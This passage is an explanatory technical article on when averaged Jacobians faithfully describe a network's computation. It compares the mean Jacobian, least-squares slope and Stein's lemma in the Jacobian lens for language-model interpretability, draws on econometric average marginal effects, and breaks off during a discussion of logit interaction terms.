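# When averaged linear approximations faithfully describe what a network computes

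## What is an averaged linear approximation, and what would make it faithful?

An averaged linear approximation is a single matrix that stands in for a nonlinear function over many inputs. To build one, a researcher works out how the function responds to small changes at each input, records each response as a matrix, and averages the matrices entry by entry. Economists average derivatives over a population to describe how one variable affects an outcome, and neural network researchers do it to describe what a stretch of a network computes. The best-known recent case is the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the internal states of language models, which a team at the AI company Anthropic presented in 2026. Anyone with enough computing time can produce such an average, but it is hard to know when it agrees with the function it replaces, and in what respect.

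### The function

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers, and the numbers in between are its activations. The layers after any point in the series form a function $f$, which takes the activations $h$ at that point and returns later activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds a result to it, computed partly by copying information from earlier positions (attention) and partly by processing each position alone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at the first layer as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. After the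 last layer, a fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. The function of interest usually maps the residual stream at some middle layer to the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one.

### Jacobian and Taylor expansion

For a function of one number, the derivative is the slope of the curve at a point. With a slope of 2, raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. A function from many numbers to many numbers has a slope for every pair of input and output, and the Jacobian is the matrix that holds them all:

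$$[J_f(h)]_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}$$

Row $i$, column $j$ gives the rate at which output $i$ rises as input $j$ rises while the other inputs stay put. The first-order Taylor expansion uses the matrix to predict the effect of a small change $\delta$:

$$f(h+\delta) = f(h) + J_f(h)\,\delta + o(\|\delta\|)$$

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than $\delta$, so the prediction is exact only in the limit as $\delta$ approaches zero. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point out that its usable radius shrinks wherever the function curves sharply. The prediction also holds only around one input.

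In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) tested how well the linear approximation holds in transformers of the GPT-2 type, using prompts such as a list of capitals that ends "The capital of Spain is". They pushed the residual stream at one layer and position in a chosen direction, recorded the change in the gap between the scores for "Madrid" and "London", and compared it with the Taylor prediction. At the site they examined most closely, the response mostly stayed within 20 percent of a straight line over a limited range of push sizes, and the error grew outside that range. Predictions and measurements agreed well when pooled over many sites, but individual sites varied more. Some followed the line closely, and at least one departed from it strongly.

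*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports a comparable figure for changes to a model's weights rather than its activations. The first-order term reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which the change altered the model's top token, and a smaller share as the changes got bigger. So the derivative is a decent guide to small changes at the input where it is taken, but this alone doesn't show that one matrix will work for many inputs.

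### Four matrices that are easy to confuse

The Jacobian at one input, $J_f(h_0)$, is the matrix in the Taylor expansion. It describes how the output changes near $h_0$. Multiplying it by the input need not give the output, although people often expect it to. For example, $f(x) = x \cdot x$ has a derivative of 6 at $x = 3$, and 6 times 3 is 18, but the output is 9. Holding one of the two factors fixed at 3 gives the linear function $3x$, which produces the correct output of 9, but its slope of 3 is half the true rate of change.

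Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did the equivalent with whole language models. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input did not give the model's output. Golden then froze the attention weights, the normalization factors and part of each activation function at their values on that prompt, and differentiated what was left. Multiplying this "detached" Jacobian by the input reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million. It does so only at that exact input, so even a nearby input requires a new matrix.

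The Jacobian at the average input, $J_f(\mu)$ with $\mu = \mathbb{E}[h]$, comes from averaging the inputs and then differentiating once. This takes little compute, but the network may never receive the average input.

The mean Jacobian, $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]$, reverses the order by differentiating at every input first and then averaging the matrices. Gurnee and colleagues use it in the Jacobian lens, averaging over prompts, over the position where the change starts, and over every position from there onwards that the change could affect.

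The least-squares slope involves no derivatives. One collects inputs and outputs and looks for the matrix $W$ and constant $b$ that make $\mathbb{E}\|f(h) - (Wh + b)\|^2$ as small as possible. This is ordinary regression, with the solution

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Regression gives the same linear map as the mean Jacobian when the inputs follow a normal distribution, but not in general. The two also differ in meaning. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, illustrates this with a model in which the concept "basketball" is active at some layer. Regression finds whatever tends to be present at the last layer in such contexts, including associations that the intermediate layers added, while the derivative isolates the effect of adding a tiny amount of "basketball".

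A cubic is enough to pull the four apart. Let $f(x) = x^3$, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Summary | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian at one input, $x = 1$ | $3x^2$ at 1 | 3 |
| Jacobian at the average input | $3x^2$ at 0 | 0 |
| Mean Jacobian | average of $3x^2$ | 1 |
| Least-squares slope | $\mathbb{E}[x^4]/\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ | 0.6 |

All four values are correct. The zero is the most misleading, because the curve is flat in the middle but the output rises from −1 to 1 over the range.

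Averaging matrices creates a further problem. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. Suppose a network passes on the first of two inputs and discards the second in half of all contexts, and does the opposite in the other half. The average Jacobian passes on both inputs at half strength, which the network never does. Ostrow and colleagues prove a larger version of this, in which every matrix has a few strong directions and many weak ones, but the average is equally strong in all directions.

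### Three tests

Interpretability researchers commonly distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg and reports that they treated faithfulness as a matter of degree. This definition is too loose to test a matrix against. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more precise one, in which an explanation is faithful relative to a given model, family of interventions and tolerance if the effects it predicts match the observed effects within that tolerance. The choice of interventions matters because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes, moving from mild to severe swaps of internal values changes the claim being tested.

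Three tests cover most of what people want from a single matrix $A$ that is supposed to describe $f$ over a population of inputs.

In the average-effect test, which is the easiest, we apply the same small change $\delta$ at every input, average the resulting changes in output, and compare that average with $A\delta$. The mean Jacobian passes by construction, because the average of the first-order effects is the average Jacobian times $\delta$. This is guaranteed only for the population of inputs used to compute the mean, since another population can have a different mean Jacobian.

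The output test is to predict $f(h)$ itself on inputs that were not used to build $A$. This requires a constant term as well as a matrix, and the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that the prediction explains. On the population used to fit it, the least-squares slope predicts at least as well as any other matrix, but it may still predict poorly. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) fitted such maps to single transformer blocks, each an attention layer and the layer that follows it. $R^2$ was about 0.95 throughout GPT-2, but in the larger Mistral 7B it ranged from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last. Replacing Mistral's last block with a linear map raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.71 points. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151 points, because errors accumulated and each replacement also gave the next block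 activations unlike those used in the original fit. The test must therefore specify what kind of new inputs it uses.

The hardest test to pass is case by case and requires $A\delta$ to match the change that $\delta$ produces at each input. One fixed matrix can pass only if the Jacobian is nearly the same at every input, meaning the function was already close to linear over that population.

A matrix that is right in every case is also right on average, but the converse is false. For example, let $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, with $x$ normally distributed. The line $y = x$ predicts every output to within 0.01, and its slope of 1 almost exactly matches the average derivative. But the true slope varies between −9 and 11, so the line is useless for predicting the effect of a very small change in $x$ at any particular point, though it is excellent for a change of 1. A test of faithfulness should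 therefore specify the size of the change.

Real tools can also rank differently on different tests of faithfulness. The Jacobian lens matches a model's next-token predictions less well than two rival readouts, but Gurnee and colleagues found that removing its directions from the residual stream disturbed the output more than removing theirs did.

### The gate

The cleanest case of an average that does well on one test and badly on another takes one line. Let

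$$y = g \cdot x$$

where $x$ follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and $g$ is a gate, independent of $x$, equal to +1 in 90% of contexts and −1 in the rest. Within any one context $y$ is perfectly linear in $x$, with slope $g$. The mean slope is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

If $x$ increases by 0.1 in every context, $y$ increases by 0.1 in nine contexts out of ten and decreases by 0.1 in the tenth. The average change in $y$ is 0.08, exactly as the mean slope of 0.8 predicts.

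Now predict $y$ itself as $0.8x$. The error is $(g - 0.8)x$, and its mean square is

$$0.9 \times 0.2^2 + 0.1 \times 1.8^2 = 0.36$$

The variance of $y$ is 1, so the prediction explains 64% of it. The least-squares slope here is also 0.8, so no other straight line in $x$ would do better. About 90% of the remaining error comes from the 10% of contexts where the gate is reversed.

The approximation is even less faithful in individual contexts, none of which has the average slope of 0.8. The predicted effect has the right sign but is a fifth too small in 90% of contexts, and it has the wrong sign in the other 10%.

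Suppose $y = g \cdot x$, where the gate $g$ is +1 in half of contexts and −1 in the other half. The mean slope is 0 and explains none of the variance in $y$, although a unit change in $x$ always moves $y$ by a full unit. The zero is correct as an average effect, but concluding from it that $x$ does not matter would be wrong in every context. If the split changes to 60/40 and the rule stays the same, the mean slope becomes 0.2 and explains 4% of the variance.

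We can also treat the gate as an input. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $g$ is $x$, which averages to 0, so the mean Jacobian over both inputs is $(0.8,\ 0)$. This Jacobian gives no weight to the gate, even though the gate decides the direction of $x$'s effect. The effect of one input depends on the value of another, which is called an interaction. If the gate is outside the inputs, for example in the wording of the prompt, the same dependence appears as heterogeneity, meaning that the derivative differs between contexts.

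Language has gates of this kind. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", which changes how a model has to process everything else. They also trained small transformers on an artificial task with a sign-flipping "key" that works much like $g$.

### Why average at all

The Jacobian at a single input avoids the gate problem, since it has the right sign in each context. Researchers average anyway, partly to save computation. The average is one matrix per layer, and applying it to an activation takes a single multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each, and found that as few as ten gave a better readout than the rival methods. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* estimates that ten prompts require ten backward passes (runs of automatic differentiation) for every entry in the residual stream vector,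 which it considers feasible even for the largest models. It also calls averaging over ordinary text a crude approach that will yield noisy directions.

The matrices are also reusable. *U-Space* (2026), which studies uncertainty in language models, estimated its mean Jacobian once per model from unlabelled text, independently of later tasks. The public *jacobian lens* collection on Hugging Face provides precomputed matrices for specific models.

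The scientific reason for averaging, according to Gurnee and colleagues, is that a Jacobian from one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and the particular use of that concept in that prompt. Averaging is meant to keep the general tendency and remove the rest, though the result is no longer exact on any single prompt. The part it removes may or may not be incidental, depending on the network and the prompts. With the gate at even odds, averaging removes the entire effect of $x$.

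## Is the average derivative the same as the best linear fit?

The mean Jacobian equals the least-squares slope when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, however nonlinear the function is. Language models probably don't meet the conditions for this equality. If they did, the Jacobian lens would also be the best linear predictor of the later layers' output.

### Trading a derivative for a density

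For a single input $x$ with probability density $p(x)$, raising every value of $x$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ changes the average output by $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[f'(x)]$, as in the average-effect test.

We can also compute that change without differentiating $f$. The shift makes some values of $x$ more common and others rarer, because the density at $x$ goes from $p(x)$ to $p(x-\varepsilon)$, or about $p(x) - \varepsilon p'(x)$. The average of $f$ therefore changes by $-\varepsilon\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx$. Both calculations describe the same shift, so they must agree. Integration by parts confirms this and shows what it requires:

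$$\int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \big[f(x)\,p(x)\big]_{-\infty}^{\infty} - \int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx$$

The boundary term, in square brackets, vanishes if $f(x)\,p(x)$ goes to zero in both tails. The remaining term is easier to interpret using the score, $s(x) = p'(x)/p(x)$, the slope of the log density. The score is positive where the density rises and negative where it falls.

Yan and colleagues write out the version for vectors. With $s(h) = \nabla \log p(h)$, the same step for output $i$ and input $j$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\partial f_i/\partial h_j] = -\mathbb{E}[f_i(h)\,s_j(h)]$. Stacking these entries into a matrix gives the score identity:

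$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)^\top]$$

The identity requires a smooth density that is positive everywhere, a differentiable $f$, and a boundary term that vanishes.

A uniform distribution breaks the first and last of these conditions. Its density is flat inside the interval, so the score there is zero, and so is the right-hand side. But the mean derivative of $x^3$ over the interval from $-\sqrt{3}$ to $\sqrt{3}$ is 3, all from the boundary term.

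Jumps in $f$ also break the identity. A function that equals −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, so its mean derivative is zero. But with standard normal inputs, its best linear fit has a slope of about 0.80. The identity still holds for functions with kinks, such as $\max(0, x)$. Most transformers have no jumps, but the output of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, can jump when the choice of sub-networks changes.

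Economists use the score identity to estimate average derivatives because they have data on people or firms but no formula to differentiate. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024) describes two methods. The first estimates the whole curve, differentiates it and averages the slopes. The second skips the curve and takes a weighted average of the observed outcomes, with weights of $-s(x)$. The second method requires dividing by an estimate of the density, which is risky where data are scarce. A 1989 estimator by Powell, Stock and Stoker avoids the division by weighting the derivatives by the density, which changes the weights on the outcomes to $-2p'(x)$.

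Neural network researchers, by contrast, can compute the Jacobian at any input with automatic differentiation, but nobody can write down the density of a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. They use the identity mainly to interpret an average Jacobian.

### Gaussian inputs

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the log density is quadratic, so its slope is linear:

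$$s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

Putting this into the score identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top]\,\Sigma^{-1} = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1} = W^*$$

This is Stein's lemma, which Charles Stein published in 1981. The right-hand side is the least-squares slope. Only a normal distribution has a linear score of this form, so for every other distribution, the average Jacobian differs from the least-squares slope for some function. The two are always equal for linear functions, because a linear function's Jacobian is the same at every input.

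For the cubic $f(x) = x^3$, the mean derivative and the least-squares slope can differ greatly. If $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the mean derivative is $3\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 3$ whatever the shape of the distribution, but the least-squares slope is $\mathbb{E}[x^4]$, which depends heavily on the tails.

| Distribution of $x$ (mean 0, variance 1) | Mean derivative | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|
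| Uniform | 3 | 1.8 |
| Normal | 3 | 3 |
| Double exponential | 3 | 6 |
| Normal with 1% outliers | 3 | 20.5 |

In the last row, 99% of inputs come from a narrow normal distribution and 1% from a wide one with a standard deviation of 5. A histogram of these inputs would look close to normal, but the slope of the best linear fit is nearly seven times the mean derivative.

The average derivative and the slope of the best linear fit can be equal even when neither describes the function well. For $x^3$ with normal inputs, both equal 3, but a line with that slope explains only 60% of the variance. With uniform inputs, the best-fit line has a slope of 1.8 and explains 84% of the variance, while a line with the average derivative of 3 as its slope explains 47%.

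### Where regression puts its weight

The least-squares slope is itself an average of derivatives, but with different weights. Yitzhaki (1996), in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, showed that a regression coefficient is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring data points. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Revised Yitzhaki*, set out the continuous version, which again comes from integration by parts:

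$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(x), x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \int f'(x)\,w(x)\,dx, \qquad w(x) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}\int_x^\infty (u-\mu)\,p(u)\,du$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. They peak at the mean of $x$ and fall to zero at both ends. The mean derivative uses the density $p(x)$ in place of $w(x)$. The two averages therefore agree for every function only if $w$ and $p$ are the same curve, which happens only for the normal distribution.

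For the uniform distribution in the table, the ratio of weight to density is $(3 - x^2)/2$, which is 1.5 in the middle and zero at the edges. Regression gives 1.8 while the plain average gives 3 because regression puts more weight on the middle, where the cubic is flattest. The outliers in the last row have the reverse effect. They are 1% of the inputs but account for 25% of the variance, and the component of the distribution that produces them receives 25% of the weight.

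Yitzhaki was concerned that when economists regress spending on income, the coefficient depends heavily on the slopes among people with high incomes, which may be undesirable for judging a policy's effect on welfare. For example, if incomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the weight on the slope at income $x$ is exactly $x$ times the density, so a person with three times the average income counts thirty times as much as a person with a tenth of the average.

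*Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) extends Yitzhaki's single-input result to regressions with control variables. The coefficient on one variable is still a weighted average of its derivatives, provided that the variable's average value given the controls is a linear function of them. Groups in which the variable varies more get more weight. If the relationship between the variable and the controls is curved, the coefficient shrinks towards zero and is also biased by the part of the variable that the controls predict but a linear function of them misses.

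This bias can create an effect where none exists. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x$ and $t$, where $x$ is standard normal and $t$ is $x^2$ plus independent noise of variance 1. The output is $y = x^2$, so its derivative with respect to $t$ is zero everywhere. But a regression of $y$ on both inputs gives $t$ a slope of 2/3, because $t$ is correlated with $x^2$, which a straight line in $x$ can't fit. This happens even though the regression includes every input. The same can happen in a residual stream, where each coordinate has thousands of others as controls and the coordinates need not be linearly related.

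### Applying the identity to the Jacobian lens

Yan and colleagues use Stein's lemma to interpret the Jacobian lens as an approximation to the best linear readout. Their function $f$ maps the residual stream at a given layer and position to the average of the final-layer residual streams from that position onwards. They split the approximation error into two parts.

One part is nonlinear. Even the best affine map leaves some error if $f$ is curved, and they measure it as

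$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(h) - \mathbb{E}[f(h)] - W^*(h-\mu)\big\|^2$$

The other part is the gap between the two matrices when the inputs are not Gaussian. They write the score as its Gaussian form plus a remainder $r(h)$, and the score identity then gives the gap exactly:

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}[f(h)])\,r(h)^\top\big]$$

The gap is zero if $h$ is Gaussian, since $r$ is then zero, or if $f$ is linear. So non-Gaussian activations alone don't prove that the gap is large, because $f$ must also curve in a way that lines up with the departure from normality.

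Yan and colleagues measured both parts layer by layer in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. Both shrank as the starting layer got closer to the last layer, and the measured total error followed the trend the theory predicted. They think this explains why the Jacobian lens often gives poor readouts in early layers.

The measurement supports that explanation only weakly. At the last layer, the function returns its input at the same position, so almost any measure of nonlinearity would fall as the layers approach it. The paper's formula for the total also adds the squared size of the matrix gap directly to a prediction error. But a gap $G$ between two slopes adds $\mathrm{tr}(G\,\Sigma\,G^\top)$ to the mean squared error, which depends on how much the activations vary in the directions where the slopes differ. The simpler sum is correct when every direction has variance 1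 and the directions are uncorrelated, which is far from true of residual streams.

*R-Lens* instead attributes the poor early readouts to errors that build up as differentiation works backwards through many layers. Its proposed remedy holds normalization factors and parts of the activation functions constant during the backward pass, without changing the activations themselves. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the modified lens read out "Japan" at layer 2, while the ordinary Jacobian lens did so only at layer 14. The remedy helped larger models but not the smallest ones tested.

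The modified lens still uses one fixed matrix per layer, so curvature that no linear map can capture can't be the main obstacle to reading early layers, at least in those models. The modified matrices may be closer to the least-squares slope than the originals are, in which case Yan and colleagues' non-Gaussian term would still matter. *R-Lens* evaluated the matrices by the concepts they surfaced and by ablation, and neither test shows whether they are closer to that slope.

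### Heavy tails

Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian premise. They describe transformer activations as "notoriously non-Gaussian", with heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and cite work from 2022 and 2024 that documented these outliers. They therefore explain the lens without Stein's lemma, in terms of how small changes grow, persist and stay consistent across contexts.

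The objection's premise is correct, but Ostrow and colleagues did not measure how far apart the two matrices are. Yan and colleagues also accept that activations aren't Gaussian, since they include a term for the deviation. The disagreement is about whether that term is small enough for "best linear readout" to be a useful description of the lens.

The table suggests caution, since outliers in 1% of inputs were enough to pull the regression slope far from the mean derivative, which stayed where it was. If a few residual stream coordinates have enormous values at a few positions, a least-squares map will largely describe what the network does at those positions. The mean Jacobian weights all positions equally, although some Jacobians are much larger than others and so still affect the mean more.

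The choice of positions also matters. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the reference code for the Jacobian lens skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, because they attract attention from later positions and have unusual statistics. Skipping them probably removes some of the worst outliers, but it doesn't make the remaining activations normally distributed.

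### When the rest of the context matters

Even if the activations were perfectly Gaussian, the mean Jacobian and the least-squares slope could still disagree, because a transformer's output depends on more than one residual stream vector.

Let the output be

$$y = a\,h + b\,c$$

where $h$ is the activation we study and $c$ is something else in the context. Both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The derivative with respect to $h$ is $a$ in every case, so the mean derivative is $a$. The regression of $y$ on $h$ gives

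$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y, h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)} = a + b\rho$$

With $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the mean derivative is 0 and the regression slope is 0.8. The model is linear and Gaussian, so neither of Yan and colleagues' error terms accounts for the difference. The mean derivative is 0 because changing $h$ has no effect on $y$. The slope is nonzero because $h$ carries information about $c$, which lets us predict 64% of the variance of $y$ from $h$. The two can also have opposite signs. With the same $\rho$, if $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, the mean derivative is 1 and the slope is −0.6.

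Stein's lemma still holds, but it applies to a function of $h$ alone. Here that function is the average output given $h$, which is what regression approximates. In the first example this average is $0.8h$, so its derivative is 0.8. A researcher who differentiates the network holds $c$ fixed, and so gets 0. Kunievsky states that, for a single variable, the two derivatives coincide when everything else affecting the outcome is independent of that variable.

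A score identity that respects context does exist. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) uses a version, credited to Powell and colleagues, in which the score comes from the density of the variable given everything else that matters. In the example, $h$ given $c$ is normal with mean $\rho c$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, so the identity becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}[y\,s(h \mid c)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(ah+bc)(h-\rho c)]}{1-\rho^2} = a$$

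This agrees with the derivative. Subtracting $\rho c$ removes the part of $h$ that the context already predicts, as does a regression that includes $c$ as a control.

In a transformer, $c$ has at least two forms. One is the residual streams at earlier positions, which feed into later layers through attention and overlap in content with the stream at the current position. In an article about France, the streams at many positions contain some information about France, and a later layer may read it from any of them.

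The text that follows a position can also make a regression differ from the average Jacobian, which matters for the Jacobian lens because it measures effects on later positions. To compute the Jacobian, a researcher runs the network on a fixed text and calculates how a change at "Michael" would affect the final layer a few words later, with those words unchanged. A regression from the same position would also pick up the fact that "Michael" is often followed by "Jordan", which brings basketball into the later residual streams whether or not the network represented basketball at "Michael". This difference would remain even if the layers in between were linear.

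### Why Jacobians and regression read different things

The "basketball" example comes from a review that Anthropic requested from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Regression picks up associations added by later layers, but the Jacobian doesn't. Nanda's explanation is that an infinitesimal increase in "basketball" is too small to set off further processing. On this account, the Jacobian readout shows only what the residual stream contains now.

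Taken literally, this argument implies too much. If activations were Gaussian and nothing outside the residual stream mattered, Stein's lemma would make the two matrices identical, however many associations the later layers added. Suppose $x$ is the strength of "basketball" and a later layer adds "Chicago" with strength $\max(0, x-2)$. The Jacobian at $x = 0$ is zero, so it does not reflect the link between the two. But the mean Jacobian includes the 2.3% of standard normal inputs above 2, where the derivative is 1. The mean derivative and the regression slope are therefore both 0.023.

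The derivative also includes associations that have no threshold. If a later layer adds half a unit of "Chicago" for every unit of "basketball", an infinitesimal amount of "basketball" produces half that amount of "Chicago", and both methods give 0.5.

The argument is much stronger if concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most contexts and strong in a few. Let $x$ be close to 0 in 99% of contexts and close to 10 in the remaining 1%, and keep the same threshold. The derivative is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, so its mean is 0.01. The regression line runs roughly from an output of 0 at $x = 0$ to an output of 8 at $x = 10$, so its slope is about 0.8. For the direct path that passes "basketball" on unchanged, both methods give 1. The mean Jacobian therefore shows "basketball" with almost no "Chicago", while regression shows both, as Nanda describes.

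Yitzhaki's weights explain the contrast. Nearly all of the regression weight falls between 0 and 10, on values of $x$ that almost never occur, and this is where the association switches on. The mean derivative uses only slopes at values that do occur, mostly $x = 0$. The small size of the change contributes to the difference only when there is also a threshold and the distribution is very non-Gaussian. Interpretability researchers widely believe that concepts in language models are sparse, so this may well be the usual case.

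Correlated context also produces this pattern. If "Chicago" is in the residual stream at an earlier position and usually appears with "basketball" at this one, regression will link the two even though no later layer computes one from the other. Nanda's broader point still holds here, since regression picks up correlated concepts that the derivative leaves out, but this case doesn't involve the extra processing that the account relies on.

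The main evidence from real models is a comparison with the tuned lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023) trained an affine map for each layer of a frozen model to turn that layer's hidden states into predictions over the vocabulary. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues consider this objective correlational, and found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. On the sushi prompt, it would read out "Tokyo" before "Japan".

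Skipping ahead is expected from regression, but it is consistent with both the sparse-concept explanation and the correlated-context one. The tuned lens is also trained to match the model's next-token distribution, not to fit a least-squares map between residual streams. The Jacobian lens covers effects on later positions too, so the two tools differ in more than whether they use derivatives.

A cleaner comparison would compute the least-squares slope and the mean Jacobian from the same activations and for the same final-layer target, then repeat the regression with the residual streams at other positions as controls. If the controls closed most of the gap between the slope and the mean Jacobian, correlated context would be the better explanation. Any remaining gap would suggest curvature combined with far-from-Gaussian activations.

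## What do average marginal effects reveal about a population, and what do they hide?

Social scientists and medical researchers averaged derivatives long before anyone did so for language models. Many of the outcomes they study are yes-or-no, and logistic regression, their usual model for such outcomes, has no single slope. It multiplies each of a person's characteristics by a coefficient, adds the results into an index $u$, and turns the index into a probability:

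$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The logistic curve is S-shaped. For a variable with coefficient $\beta$, the derivative of the probability is $\beta\,p(1-p)$, which peaks at $0.25\beta$ when $p$ is one half and falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. An extra year of age therefore changes the predicted risk of illness most for people whose risk is near 50%. Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2019) point out in *Marginal Effects*, a guide for medical readers, that the effect of age can differ between men and women even if the model has no term linking age to sex.

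The average marginal effect (AME) summarizes these derivatives by calculating one for each person, at that person's own characteristics, and taking the mean:

$$\mathrm{AME}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x^{(i)})}{\partial x_j}$$

For a neural network, the average marginal effect is one entry of the mean Jacobian. The marginal effect at the mean (MEM) is the derivative for a person with average characteristics, and corresponds to the Jacobian at the average input. Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski note that this average person can be "50% pregnant".

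Suppose a variable in a logit model has a coefficient of 1, and half the population has an index of −3 and the other half +3. Their probabilities are 4.7% and 95.3%, and the derivative is about 0.045 in both halves, so the average marginal effect (AME) is about 0.045. The average index is 0, where the derivative is 0.25, but nobody in the population has that index. The marginal effect at the mean (MEM) is therefore more than five times the AME.

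The AME is correct for every individual here, but only for very small changes. If the variable rises by 3 for everyone, the AME predicts an increase of about 14 percentage points. In fact, the probability rises by 45 points in the lower half and 4.5 in the upper half, an average of 25.

In *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, Mize (2019) prefers the AME to the MEM but says that the two rarely differ dramatically in practice. That may be true of survey data, where many people are close to average, but there is less reason to expect it for a function with many bends. *NIMO* (2025) presents a neural network designed so that each variable's MEM equals a readable coefficient, and warns that in other highly nonlinear functions the MEM may miss how much a variable matters.

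### Opposite effects and unequal groups

Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in 52% of patients and lowers it by 10 points in the other 48%. Its average marginal effect is 0.4 points, the same as for a drug that raises everyone's chance by 0.4 points. More data would make the estimate of this average more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two drugs. The standard deviation of the individual effects would, since it is about 10 points for the first drug and zero for the second. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) warn in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* that such cancellation can falsely suggest that a variable has no influence.

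One remedy is to calculate a separate AME for each group, but these AMEs can differ either because the groups respond differently to the same exposure or because their exposures differ. Serrano-Serrat (2026), in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, uses the example of how extreme temperatures harm the health of richer and poorer people. Suppose harm equals the square of exposure in both groups, and average exposure is 1 for the richer group and 2 for the poorer. The derivative is twice the exposure, so the group AMEs are 2 and 4. Yet a richer and a poorer person with the same exposure would be harmed equally by the same further increase.

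The difference between the group AMEs shows which group would suffer more from a general rise in temperatures, given current exposure. To find out whether richer people are better at sheltering from heat, we have to compare slopes at equal exposure and average the differences. Serrano-Serrat shows that the two comparisons agree if the effects are linear or if exposure has the same distribution in both groups.

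A network's mean Jacobian may differ between computer code and prose because the network treats the same activation differently in each, or because it applies the same curved function to different activations.

Fitting a straight line within each group does not solve the problem. Regression applies its own weights to the slopes, and Serrano-Serrat finds that linear interaction models give biased answers to both questions when effects are curved. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, also criticize these models for restrictive functional forms and for comparing groups with limited overlap. *Interacting With Curves*, by Uri Simonsohn, reports that such models can detect a nonexistent interaction 100% of the time in realistic situations.

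### The dispute over interaction terms

Researchers who suspect that one variable changes the effect of another often add the product of the two to their model and treat its coefficient as the interaction. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that this fails in nonlinear models. If $u = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \beta_{12}x_1x_2$, the interaction effect on the probability is

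$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = \beta_{12}\,p(1-p) + (\beta_1+\beta_{12}x_2)(\beta_2+\beta_{12}x_1)\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

Most researchers had considered only the $\beta_{12}\,p(1-p)$ term. The rest comes from the bend in the S-curve, and it can be larger and have the opposite sign. *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) gives an example with $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ and $\beta_{12} = 0.25$. The effect of raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 grows by 11 percentage points as $x_2$ goes from −2 to −1 but shrinks by 8 points as $x_2$ goes from 1 to 2, even though the coefficient on the product is positive.

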